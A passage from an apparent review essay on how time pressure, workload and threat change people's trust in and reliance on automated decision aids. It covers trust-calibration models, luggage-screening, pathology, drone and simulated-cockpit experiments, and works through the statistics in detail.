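Under these theories, pressure could have four effects. The simplest is deference, in which the operator follows the computer more often, whether it is right or wrong, because she has no attention to spare for checking it. This is a prediction about reliance rather than trust.

Her trust may also be out of date because she checks too little. According to Lee and See, trust follows a machine's performance with a delay. A fault has its largest effect at once and a smaller effect for some time afterwards. Suppose that each check moves the operator's estimate of the computer's accuracy a fifth of the way towards its current accuracy, on average, and that enemy jamming then cuts the computer's accuracy from 90% to 50%. If she checks every warning, her estimate will fall to about 63% after five warnings. If she has time to check only one of the five, it will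 still be 82%. Outdated trust can also be too low, for instance if engineers repair the computer and she doesn't notice the improvement.

Too few checks can distort trust even when the computer's accuracy doesn't change. Suppose it errs in 6 of 20 events and the operator has time to check only 5, chosen at random. She can pick them in 15,504 ways, 2,002 of which include no errors, so she has about a 13% chance of seeing no errors.

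| Errors she sees in 5 checks | Probability | Accuracy she would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 80% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 60% |
| 3 or more | 13.1% | 40% or less |

If a computer is 70% accurate and each operator checks it five times, about one operator in eight would conclude that it never errs, and about as many would conclude that it is wrong more often than right. Making so few checks can therefore lead operators to trust the computer too much or too little. A researcher who averaged many such operators' estimates would get 70% and might call their trust well calibrated, although none of them had inferred the right figure. With ten checks, the chance of seeing no errors would fall to about 0.5%, and so would the chance of seeing errors in at least 60% of the checks.

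The example assumes that she checks warnings at random. If she checks only the ones that look odd to her, she will probably find a higher share of errors than average and underrate the computer.

Feedback may then widen the differences in the operators' trust. Those who saw no errors will check less, and those who saw three may stop using the computer. Lee and See similarly argue that a small difference in initial trust can lead one person to switch a machine on and another to work by hand, after which the first comes to trust it more and the second less. How easily the second person can correct this depends on the machine. An operator who ignores a warning can still see whether it was right, but one who runs a pump by hand can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it.

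Threat might make the operator reject the computer after one alarming error rather than defer to it. Lee and See report that a machine's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it, and that a small but unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. People who expect a machine to be perfect may also stop using it when they discover that it isn't. These findings concern errors in general, so the prediction about threat also assumes that fear makes a vivid error count for more. If it does, trust will often fall too far, because one error is weak evidence that a computer is unreliable. A computer that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in twenty events.

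Finally, an overloaded operator might form one judgment of several machines, because keeping a separate record of each takes attention and memory. Suppose she works with four automated aids, three of which are right 95% of the time and one 55% of the time. If she trusts each of them according to their average accuracy, 85%, she will trust the three good ones slightly too little and the bad one far too much. In the experiments Lee and See describe, people kept such judgments separate. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Lee and See add that this depends on operators' goals and the information they get. Whether overload makes people merge their judgments is a separate question.

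### When following the machine is right

Deferring to a machine under pressure can be the best policy, although it is commonly treated as a failure. Suppose that an operator judges 90% of aircraft correctly when she has plenty of time and 65% when she is hurried, and that the computer is right 80% of the time in both cases. With plenty of time, she should use her own judgment, because always following the computer would result in ten fewer correct decisions per hundred. When hurried, she should always follow the computer, which would result in fifteen more. Her reliance should rise from zero to 100%, even though the computer is no more accurate than before and she has no reason to trust it more.

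If the computer were right only 60% of the time, a hurried person who would be right 65% of the time on her own would make five fewer correct decisions in a hundred by following it. Relying on the computer more when hurried is therefore a mistake only if the computer is less accurate than the hurried person.

This argument assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose instead that the computer's 20 errors in a hundred are all missed attacks, while the hurried operator's 35 are all false alarms. If a missed attack is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the computer's errors do as much harm as 40 false alarms and hers do only as much as 35, so she should rely on herself.

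It also assumes that she has no useful way to combine the two judgments. If her errors and the computer's are independent, she will disagree with it about 41 of every 100 aircraft when she is hurried. The computer will be right about 28 of these and she will be right about 13. If she can't tell which 13, her best policy is to follow the computer every time. But if she feels surer of her answer in some of the 13, she can keep her answer in those cases and do better than the computer alone. If she recognised all 13, her accuracy would rise from 80% to 93%.

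The computer must also remain 80% accurate when the operator is rushed, but an attack that rushes her could also jam its radar. She also needs a rough idea of her own accuracy. If she believes she is still right 90% of the time, she will reject advice she should follow, even though she trusts the computer the right amount.

### Trust against self-confidence

Several formal models include a comparison between an operator's trust in the machine and her confidence in herself. Lee and See report that operators tend to work by hand when they have high self-confidence and little trust in the automation, and to use the automation when they have little self-confidence. Gao and Lee turned this into a mathematical model, which *Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) summarises. A simulated operator forms beliefs about how well the machine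 works and how well she works by hand, and revises them with experience. She switches to the machine when her trust exceeds her self-confidence by a certain margin, and back when it falls short by the same margin, so her reliance lags behind her trust.

Morita and colleagues adapted the idea to a task that leaves little time for reflection. In an experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, 63 people steered a circle along a winding line that scrolled down a screen. They could press the space bar at any time to hand over to an automatic controller or take back control. Steering commands sometimes failed. The experimenters set the success rates of the controller and of manual steering separately, each at five levels from 30% to 70%, and gave people 40 seconds with each of the 25 combinations. People used the controller more when it worked better and when their own steering worked worse.

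To explain this, Morita and colleagues built a simulated participant in ACT-R, a computer model of perception, memory and action in which every step takes a realistic amount of time. Applying one rule, for example, takes 50 milliseconds. The simulated participant gives each possible action a value and updates it after every reward:

*new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward − old value)*

This is the same gradual adjustment as in the jamming example, where each check also closed a fifth of the gap. The reward depends on how far the circle has travelled. The value of staying with the controller represents trust, and the value of staying with manual steering represents self-confidence. The simulated participant can switch only when the other mode's value is at least as high as the current one's.

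The model accounted for about 95% of the variation in controller use across conditions. Without this comparison or an adjustment for rewards that arrive at irregular intervals, it accounted for 46%. The full model still switched back and forth more often than people did.

The simulated participant comes to rely on whichever mode works better without ever deliberating. This casts doubt on the assumption that people must deliberate to rely on a machine appropriately. But participants saw the result of every movement immediately, whereas an operator classifying aircraft does not. The line also scrolled at the same speed for everyone, so the study didn't test how a faster pace would affect reliance.

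In the model, trust changes only while the automated controller is steering. A person who stops using the controller after it performs badly therefore will not learn that it has recovered until her own steering gets bad enough that she tries it again.

### Trust from remembered cases

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, also used ACT-R, but their simulated operators learn from individual memories. Each memory records the situation, the choice and the outcome. To predict how well an aid will do, a simulated operator averages the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the current one and come to mind easily. How easily a memory comes to mind depends on its activation:

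*activation = log(sum of t^−0.5 over all past occurrences) + random noise*

Here *t* is the time since an occurrence. An occurrence 1 unit of time ago adds 1 to the sum, and one 100 units ago adds 0.1. Recent and frequent experiences therefore count most, and trust requires no mechanism beyond ordinary memory.

Participants searched aerial images for a red circle. Before each search, they chose between an automated aid and a human commander. The aid pointed to a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander took five seconds and was always right. Participants also saw how old the aid's data were, how many sensors had detected the target, or both. Across these conditions, people's average ratings of the aid's reliability ranged from 74% to 82%, and estimates from Lebiere and colleagues' model ranged from 77% to 81%, all above the true 70%. The human data came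 from only 16 people and had also been used to develop the model.

They then simulated an enemy who sabotages the aid and lowers its overall reliability to about 63%. When the extra failures came at random, simulated operators chose the commander in 27% to 40% of trials, depending on the information they saw, compared with 19% to 32% without sabotage. When about as many failures came in the first third of the trials, they chose him in 34% to 49%. Concentrating the failures in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out. Early failures did the most damage because the simulated operators had little good experience to offset them. Sabotaging the commander early had the reverse effect, with operators choosing the aid in 85% to 90% of trials, although it was no better than before.

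The effect of early failures on trust itself is less clear. Lebiere and colleagues write that the model's estimate of the aid's reliability fell significantly, but their results table puts it at 81% to 83%, slightly higher than without sabotage. If the table is right, the model predicts that people will use the aid less while rating it as highly as before.

The study did not vary time pressure or workload. Applying the model to an overloaded operator would require a further assumption, such as that she notices fewer failures or stores fewer cases. Her estimate would then depend on a few memories and become as erratic as in the example of the five checks. Morita and colleagues also object that recalling memories takes too long for decisions in a fast task. The model may therefore better explain how an operator chooses machines before a watch than how she reacts to a warning within seconds.

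### Advice as evidence and advice as a trigger

Evidence-accumulation models can also describe how advice affects a single decision. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) fitted such a model to people's choices and response times in an air traffic control task that required them to detect conflicts between aircraft. The aim was to distinguish two ways of using an automated aid. The aid's advice can influence how people process the information about the aircraft, or it can count directly towards a response.

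People mainly treated an aid that was right 75% of the time as an adviser, but when the aid was right 95% of the time, its advice counted directly towards their responses. Those who used advice more directly also tended to report more trust in the aid, which suggests one way trust could turn into reliance. In both cases, good advice made people more accurate than people without an aid, and bad advice made them less accurate. When they gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did for matching decisions without an aid, and an operator in a hurry may not have that extra time.

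Haste could also lead an operator to act on an aid's advice without checking it, even if she trusts the aid no more than before. In the earlier example without a computer, the operator who waited until the cues for one answer led by three was 93% sure when she decided. An aid that is right 95% of the time would make her surer than that on its own, so she could reasonably respond at once. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, she would also have to look at the aircraft. But if haste lowers her threshold to a lead of one cue, she will settle for being 70% sure, and the weaker aid will be enough on its own. Loft's experiment varied the aid's reliability but not the time available, so it did not test this.

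### A simulation in which workload improved calibration

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the common account. In the simulation, five people and five robots share tasks for about 33 simulated hours. People's trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises when they see a robot succeed and falls when they see it fail. The average calibration error, which is the difference between people's trust and the robots' capability, was 11.45 points with 30 tasks at the start. In a scenario with 60 tasks, it was 8.93 points, the lowest of the five scenarios. Kalluri suggests that people may calibrate their trust better when they interact with robots continuously.

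However, the busy scenario also differed in other ways. The share of tasks that people and robots had to do together rose from 40% to 80%, and the robots' autonomy fell from 70% to 30%. The robots' reliability was 70% in both scenarios. Average trust was 58.62 in the normal scenario and 61.36 in the busy one, and the calibration errors almost equal the differences between these averages and 70. So the simulated people trusted the robots too little in both scenarios, but the shortfall was slightly smaller in the busy one.

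The additional teamwork may explain this. In the simulation, the share of joint tasks correlated with trust at 0.39, whereas the meta-analysis that Kalluri used as a benchmark found 0.27 for team factors in real studies. Four of the eight correlations, including this one, fell outside the benchmark's margin of error. The simulation also has workload cause stress, which impairs people's work, but Kalluri describes no rule that makes busy people notice fewer of the robots' errors, which is how Parasuraman and Manzey would expect workload to do harm.

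A simulation can show what follows from its rules, including consequences its designer did not foresee. Kalluri's simulation suggests that a heavy workload need not worsen the calibration of trust if people still see how the robots perform. It can't show whether busy people do see this, because the designer decided that in advance. A rise in trust also doesn't always bring it closer to a machine's capability. In another of Kalluri's scenarios, average trust rose from about 70 to 73 even though the robots were only 40% reliable.

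## Experiments on time pressure

In a typical experiment on time pressure, everyone does the same task with the same automated aid, but some people have less time to decide. Much of this work starts from the hypothesis that hurried people rely more on automation to cope with the added workload. One example is *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010), which is about planning missile strikes. To judge whether relying more on the aid is sensible, researchers need to know how accurate people are without it at each time limit, and how accurate the aid is on its own.

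### Searching for targets with a drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. People with little time were more likely to depend on the aid than people who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

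The drop in performance with the unreliable aid has two possible causes. Hurried people may have followed more wrong advice, or they may have searched less well because they had less time. Poorer searching would lower performance even if people relied on the aid no more than before, so the drop alone does not prove that they relied on it too much.

Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could stop people from ignoring highly reliable automation. But someone would have to know beforehand that the automation was reliable and would remain so.

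A later paper from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), describes another experiment by Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. Anyone who did better must have overruled the aid correctly more often than incorrectly, so time pressure had not made these people simply copy its answers.

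The 2013 paper also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, as expected if it helps by making people defer to an aid that is more accurate than they are. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time, and people working alone are right on about 70% of hard images and 93% of easy ones. Always deferring to the aid would raise their accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the hard images but only about two on the easy ones.

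### Screening luggage

In the two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020), participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, and many of them would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

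In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) examined how time pressure changes the way people search. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. One group had 5 seconds per image and the other had 10. Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece by moving a small window with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of it they searched. Each person judged 120 images alone and 120 with an aid that indicated "no threat" or "threat item" before the image appeared. The aid was right 85% of the time.

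Participants judged 90.4% of the images correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7% when they had 5, across the conditions with and without the aid. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), and the aid did not reduce the drop in accuracy under time pressure. The researchers found no evidence that hurried participants relied on the aid more.

The paper suggests several reasons why its result differs from the earlier ones. The earlier experiments put people under much stronger time pressure, which may have forced them to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and the aid was only moderately reliable. By following it every time, the unhurried group would have lost about five points of accuracy and the hurried group would have gained about one. Ignoring the aid was therefore sensible for the unhurried group and made little difference to the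 hurried group's accuracy.

The hurried participants could still have used the aid more selectively. In every 60 images, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. Its "no threat" announcements were right 22 times out of 23 (96%), but its "threat item" announcements were right only 29 times out of 37 (78%). Suppose a hurried participant had accepted every "no threat" and judged only the flagged images herself, with her group's usual accuracy of 83.7%. If her errors were unrelated to the aid's, she would have been right about 88% of the time. Participants searched less of the weapon-free images when they had the aid, so they probably gave some weight to "no threat". But the researchers had told them only that the aid could make both kinds of error, not how often it made each.

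Haste also made people rely more on what they had learned about where weapons usually appeared. Seven in ten weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with 5 seconds were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, but location made no difference for those with 10 seconds. This fits the prediction that expectations matter more when people decide sooner. So haste can strengthen a rule of thumb about where to look without making people defer to a machine.

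Some of the hurried group's errors may reflect running out of time rather than poor judgment. The researchers counted a failure to answer in time as "no weapon", so a participant who spotted a knife just as the clock ran out would have been scored as missing it. This may partly explain why time pressure increased missed weapons by 9.4 points but false alarms by only 4.0.

This is one of the few experiments on time pressure that included questions about trust. On a four-point scale, hurried participants rated the aid's reliability at 2.43 on average, compared with 2.73 in the unhurried group, and its usefulness at 2.68, compared with 3.15. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. The difference in usefulness ratings is more than twice its standard error, but the difference in reliability ratings is less than twice its standard error. Time pressure may therefore have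 lowered trust in the aid rather than causing overtrust, even though the aid was equally accurate for both groups. The hurried group's frustration ratings were also nearly twice as high, so its lower ratings of the aid may partly reflect annoyance with the task.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched for letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. The time limit changed from trial to trial in one experiment and between blocks of trials in the other. In both, time pressure made people worse at distinguishing images with a target from images without one when they worked alone, but not when they had the aid. Participants searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which the researchers take as a sign that they followed the aid without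 checking thoroughly.

The participants did worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure, so they would have done better to overrule it less often, even though their behavior seems like complacency.

### Advice before or after a person's own look

Rieger and Manzey's two luggage experiments differed in when participants saw the aid's advice. In the first, they saw it before they inspected the image, and time pressure made participants less accurate whether or not they had an aid. In the second, they inspected the image, saw the advice, and then made their final decision, and time pressure reduced accuracy only among those who worked without an aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if its advice follows the person's own assessment.

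A likely explanation is that people who look first form their own judgment, so a disagreement is a sign that either they or the aid made a mistake. People who see the advice first may look only for evidence that confirms it and stop once they find some, especially if they are in a hurry.

The earlier example of the operator and her computer shows how much information can be lost this way. When she is hurried, she judges 65% of aircraft correctly and the computer judges 80% correctly. If she looks first and their errors are independent, they agree on 59 aircraft in every 100 and are right about 52 of these, or 88%. Now suppose she sees the advice first and adopts it without really looking half the time. They agree on about 80 aircraft and are right about 66 of these, or 83%. Agreement is now weaker evidence that they are right, because she is sometimes only repeating the computer's answer.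 She also has half as many disagreements to prompt her to think again.

However, Rieger and Manzey varied the order between two experiments, so other differences between the experiments, such as their participants, may have contributed. Their later visual search experiments also make it doubtful that advice must come second. People searched less when they had the aid, so they probably saw its advice before they had finished looking, and time pressure still did them no harm. The order may matter less when an aid is so reliable that people lose little by copying it.

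### Pathologists with an imperfect aid

The participants in these searches were not trained professionals doing their usual work. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) report a single experiment that came closer to real working conditions. Its 28 participants worked in pathology, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a routine task that helps to determine whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate shown. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors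 on the rest.

Without the AI, the pathologists' estimates were off by an average of 13.55 percentage points when they had no time limit and 15.29 when they were hurried. With the AI, the averages were 11.74 and 12.23. The improvement with the AI was statistically significant. Haste appeared to increase errors less with the AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. The round with the AI always came second, so practice may also have helped.

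The researchers then looked for automation bias. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, a pathologist switched to the AI's side of this threshold, having been on the other side two weeks earlier. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of the 560 estimates. They must be a larger share of the cases in which a correct first estimate was followed by wrong advice, because many of the 560 estimates started out wrong or came with correct advice.

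Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. But they seemed more severe when pathologists were under time pressure, with an average error of 27.79 points compared with 19.42 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because they had so few cases. If the cases are independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

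Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without any advice. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day might well estimate 27% two weeks later. To find out how often this happens, the researchers would have needed a group that judged the images twice without the AI.

The evidence that haste increased reliance is stronger. The researchers measured reliance by how far the second estimate had moved from the first, compared with how far it still was from the AI's:

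*reliance = |second − first| ÷ (|second − first| + |second − AI|)*

Reliance measures how far a pathologist moves from her first estimate toward the AI's, from 0 if she keeps her own to 1 if she adopts the AI's. If she first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she then answers 50%, her reliance is 0.5. In the 2026 analysis, average reliance was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In the 2024 report, the averages were 0.49 and 0.55.

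As the 2026 paper acknowledges, this measure ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist in the example answered 30%, she would have moved away from the AI's estimate, but the formula would still give her a reliance of 0.25. Random variation between the two rounds can therefore look like reliance. A second analysis, which accounts for direction, estimated how much weight the first estimate and the AI's estimate had in the final answer. Without time pressure, the weights were 0.57 for the pathologists' own estimates and 0.41 for the AI's. With time pressure, they were 0.50 and 0.48. The pathologists therefore seem to have gone from favouring their own judgment to treating the two almost equally.

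The pathologists may well have been sensible to give the AI more weight when they were hurried, since their own first estimates were less accurate then. The experiment does not show whether they gave it too much weight, because that depends on how accurate the AI was by itself. The overall increase in weight also does not show whether they became worse at recognising the images on which the AI was wrong.

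More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, though only two participants were in the lowest group. Reliance also fell slightly as pathologists' confidence in their unaided estimates increased, but it rose by 0.08 for each point of confidence in their aided estimates. Confidence may make people defer to the AI, or agreeing with the AI may make them more confident. The analysis left out time pressure, so it cannot show whether experience protects people from the effects of haste.

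Rosbach and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted students' performance with help from an AI. Participants were less able to move away from the AI's suggestion when time was short. In both experiments, people made numerical estimates or predictions and could compromise between their own number and the AI's, whereas a luggage screener must either open the bag or let it pass.

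### An hour to write a program, four seconds to order a strike

Time pressure can also come from a deadline that is hours away. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recruited 40 freelance software developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded each developer's screen, keystrokes and mouse, and divided the work into steps. For each step that involved AI, they then had a language model estimate the steps that an average person would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

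*offloading score = (steps without AI − steps taken) ÷ steps without AI*

A developer who took 120 steps for work that would have taken 200 without AI would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with the one-hour limit also more often reused the AI's output directly (25.6% of labelled interactions compared with 11.9%) and less often rejected it (15.6% compared with 22.8%). Other measures of reliance, such as the share of code that came from the AI, did not differ significantly between the groups.

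Developers in both groups rated their mental load almost the same (3.63 and 3.56), so overload probably does not explain the difference in reliance. A developer with one hour can decide calmly at the start to let the AI do more of the work.

The study is partly circular as evidence that haste increases reliance, because Padmakumar and colleagues treated that effect as established and used it to test their score. They call the evidence for the effect robust and cite seven papers, including Rice and colleagues' experiment, a 2024 paper by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues on the trade-off between accuracy and time, and a 2025 face-matching study by Alysha Hua and colleagues. The seven do not include the luggage experiments, which found no clear increase in reliance.

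The offloading score also doesn't show whether developers relied on AI too much, so the researchers asked them ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers who offloaded more knew slightly less (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of people who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs well, some of whom had used the AI to learn. But they chose whom to leave out after seeing the results, so the second figure is weak evidence. One risk of overreliance they mention is "cognitive surrender", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's term in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) for letting an AI's answer replace one's own reasoning. Poor recall of a program might be a sign of such surrender, but the developers had little reason to study their programs, since they had only sixty minutes and would never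 see them again.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, used a task much closer to the situation on the warship. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In some cases the right decision was clear, while in others an attack might kill civilians and holding back might endanger allied troops. In half of the conditions, an AI recommended a decision after participants had reviewed the details.

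The researchers expected haste to make participants rely too much on the AI. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the cases that clearly justified it, 1.8% of those that clearly did not, and 60.3% of the morally difficult ones. The paper reports no effect of haste or the AI on these percentages, and it does not report how often participants followed the AI's advice.

Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 70.8 on average when they had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15. AI advice had a larger effect, with an average rating of 69.1 with it and 75.2 without it. Salatino and colleagues say the effect of haste supports the hypothesis that time pressure may lead to overreliance. But the average for haste includes decisions that participants made without any AI, and people can reasonably feel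 less responsible for a choice they had only four seconds to make. Participants could also feel less responsible for a decision without having changed it.

### Sensible reliance and miscalibrated trust

The effect of haste on reliance is easier to judge when one asks who was the better judge under time pressure.

| Experiment | Better judge in a hurry | Effect of haste on reliance | What it suggests |
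|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, reliable aid | Probably the aid | Increase | Sensible shift |
| Rice and colleagues, unreliable aid | Probably the person | Increase | Possible over-reliance |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | About equal | No clear change | Too little selectivity |
| Rieger and Manzey, visual search | The aid | Less searching | Still too little reliance |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | Unknown | Small increase | Probably sensible on average |

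The table omits the developers and the cadets because their experiments did not compare the accuracy of people and AI. Of the experiments in the table, only the one with an unreliable drone aid suggests that hurried people relied on a machine too much overall. People with good aids more often relied on them too little, even when hurried.

People can rely on an aid as often as they should overall and still be poor at telling its right advice from its wrong advice. The best evidence that time pressure impairs this ability comes from an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), which mainly tested whether a more transparent aid would help. As Salatino and colleagues describe it, participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject an aid's advice. They noticed fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. People who miss more of an aid's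 errors will follow more of its wrong advice, even if following the aid more often is sensible overall.

This does not show that participants trusted the aid more, since they might have suspected an error and not had time to confirm it. Even for reliance, researchers can draw different conclusions from the same results. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence of overreliance, and say that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can follow an aid less often when time is short and still accept much of its bad advice.

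Most of these experiments measured performance, agreement or workload rather than trust. *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure*, for example, measured how quickly 24 students processed drone images, how accurately they found targets and how much workload they felt. To test whether time pressure makes people slower to update their trust, researchers could lower an aid's reliability halfway through and ask hurried and unhurried people to estimate its accuracy at regular intervals. If it does, the hurried group's estimates should fall more slowly. The luggage ratings cannot show this, because participants gave them only once and the aid's reliability never changed.

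Nobody was in danger in these experiments. The luggage was a set of stored images, no patient was waiting for the pathologists' results, and the cadets' strikes were simulated. This makes it easier to attribute the results to time pressure rather than fear, but it also means that they apply only to time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists are usually hurried by the number of cases waiting, not by a countdown on each one. At work, a hurried pathologist can spend five seconds on an easy slide and save time for a hard one, which the experiment did not allow.

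## Experiments on workload and divided attention

At work, people are usually short of time because they have several things to do at once. A countdown shortens every step of a decision, whereas an extra task takes attention away from some steps and may not affect others. An operator who steers a drone by hand while a computer monitors the radar may look at the radar less, and so learn less about how well the computer is doing. To study this, experimenters usually give people one manual task and an automated alarm to help with another, then make the manual task harder. Many of these experiments also measured trust.

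### The simulated cockpit

Much of this work uses the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program from NASA's Langley Research Center that simulates a pilot's tasks. *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical version. In the tracking task, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a dotted square. In the monitoring task, they watch four gauges that show the temperature and pressure of two engines. In the fuel task, they refill two draining tanks by switching pumps on and off. Some experiments add radio messages to answer.

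The alarm helps with the gauges. A green light means the engines are normal, and a red light warns of a fault. If the warning is real, the participant clicks both lights and then the faulty gauge. If it is false, she only resets the lights. To increase the load, the experimenters double the frequency of the disturbance that pushes the circle off course, without changing how the alarm works.

Most reports of these experiments describe the alarm as 70% reliable. In the 2020 and 2022 experiments by Tetsuya Sato's group, this meant that seven in ten warnings were real and the rest were false. The alarm never missed a fault, so participants could have ignored the gauges until the red light came on without losing anything. Looking at the gauges less was therefore not necessarily complacency. But participants had no way of knowing beforehand that the alarm would catch every fault. In the 2020 experiment,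 for example, the researchers told them only that it was imperfect.

The group's main questionnaire measures trust in what a machine does (performance-based), how it works (process-based) and why its designers built it (purpose-based). Participants rate five statements about performance-based trust from 1 to 12, so scores for that type range from 5 to 60.

### Lower trust in an unchanged alarm

In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) recorded the eye movements of people who tracked a circle while monitoring gauges with an unreliable alarm. When tracking was harder, participants looked at the monitoring display less and reported less trust in the alarm, even though it was 70% reliable at both levels of difficulty. Performance-based and process-based trust fell, but purpose-based trust did not.

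The busier participants trusted the alarm less and also looked at it less. If overload made people overtrust machines, as is commonly thought, they should have trusted it more. By contrast, Lee and See, and Parasuraman and Manzey, describe cycles in which people neglect a machine because it seems dependable.

There are two ways to explain why trust and looking fell together. People may have paid less attention to the alarm, formed a wrong impression of its behaviour and so trusted it less. Or the load may have lowered their trust first, and they then paid less attention to an alarm they considered useless. In their first experiment, Karpinsky and colleagues found that trust statistically accounted for part of the link between load and looking, which fits the second explanation, but this result did not recur in their second experiment. Even if it had, the analysis could not have shown whether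 trust or attention fell first, because the experimenters varied only the load.

### When poor performance had a cost

In 2020, Sato, Yusuke Yamani and colleagues at Old Dominion University in Virginia tested whether load lowers trust only when nothing is at stake. Participants with nothing to lose might neglect the gauges when tracking gets difficult. The researchers divided 40 students into two groups and told one that anyone who performed poorly would have to repeat the experiment, a threat they never carried out. The other group received no threat. Every participant spent 20 minutes on easy tracking and 20 on hard tracking, and rated the alarm halfway through each. The threat raised perceived risk, which the first group rated at 44.36 on a scale from 5 to 60 and the second at 30.02.

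In the group without a penalty, performance-based trust was lower when tracking was hard (42.84) than when it was easy (46.31). In the group that faced a penalty, trust was higher when tracking was hard (48.47) than when it was easy (45.21). Load therefore seemed to lower trust when little was at stake and raise it when participants had something to lose. In the introduction to the same research group's 2022 paper, Sato and colleagues incorrectly reverse this pattern, writing that load reduces trust only when people perceive a high risk.

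The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. A factor of 1 favours neither possibility, and researchers often treat anything below 3 as barely worth mentioning. The factor for the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups in how load affected trust, was 4.60. If an interaction was considered as likely as not beforehand, this raises its probability to about 82%. But the factor was only 1.88 for the rise in the penalty group, and 0.75 for the fall in the other group, which slightly favours no effect. There is therefore some evidence that load affected the two groups differently, but little that it affected trust in either group alone.

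The harder task also probably did not overload anyone. Participants rated their workload at 51.7 when tracking was hard and 49.8 when it was easy, on a scale from 6 to 126, and the data favoured no difference by about three to one. The researchers suggest that the harder version mainly required more hand movements rather than more attention. When tracking was hard, participants looking at the gauges were somewhat more likely to move their gaze straight back to the circle, but they did not clearly spend less time on the gauges overall.

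If trust did rise in the penalty group, it is unclear whether it rose too far. The questionnaire measures how much people think the alarm helps them perform well, and an alarm may help more when they are busy and mistakes are penalized. A higher score could therefore be accurate even though the alarm was right no more often. The penalty was also mild. Students may want to avoid repeating a dull task without feeling anything like the fear of a missile.

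### Priorities and interruptions

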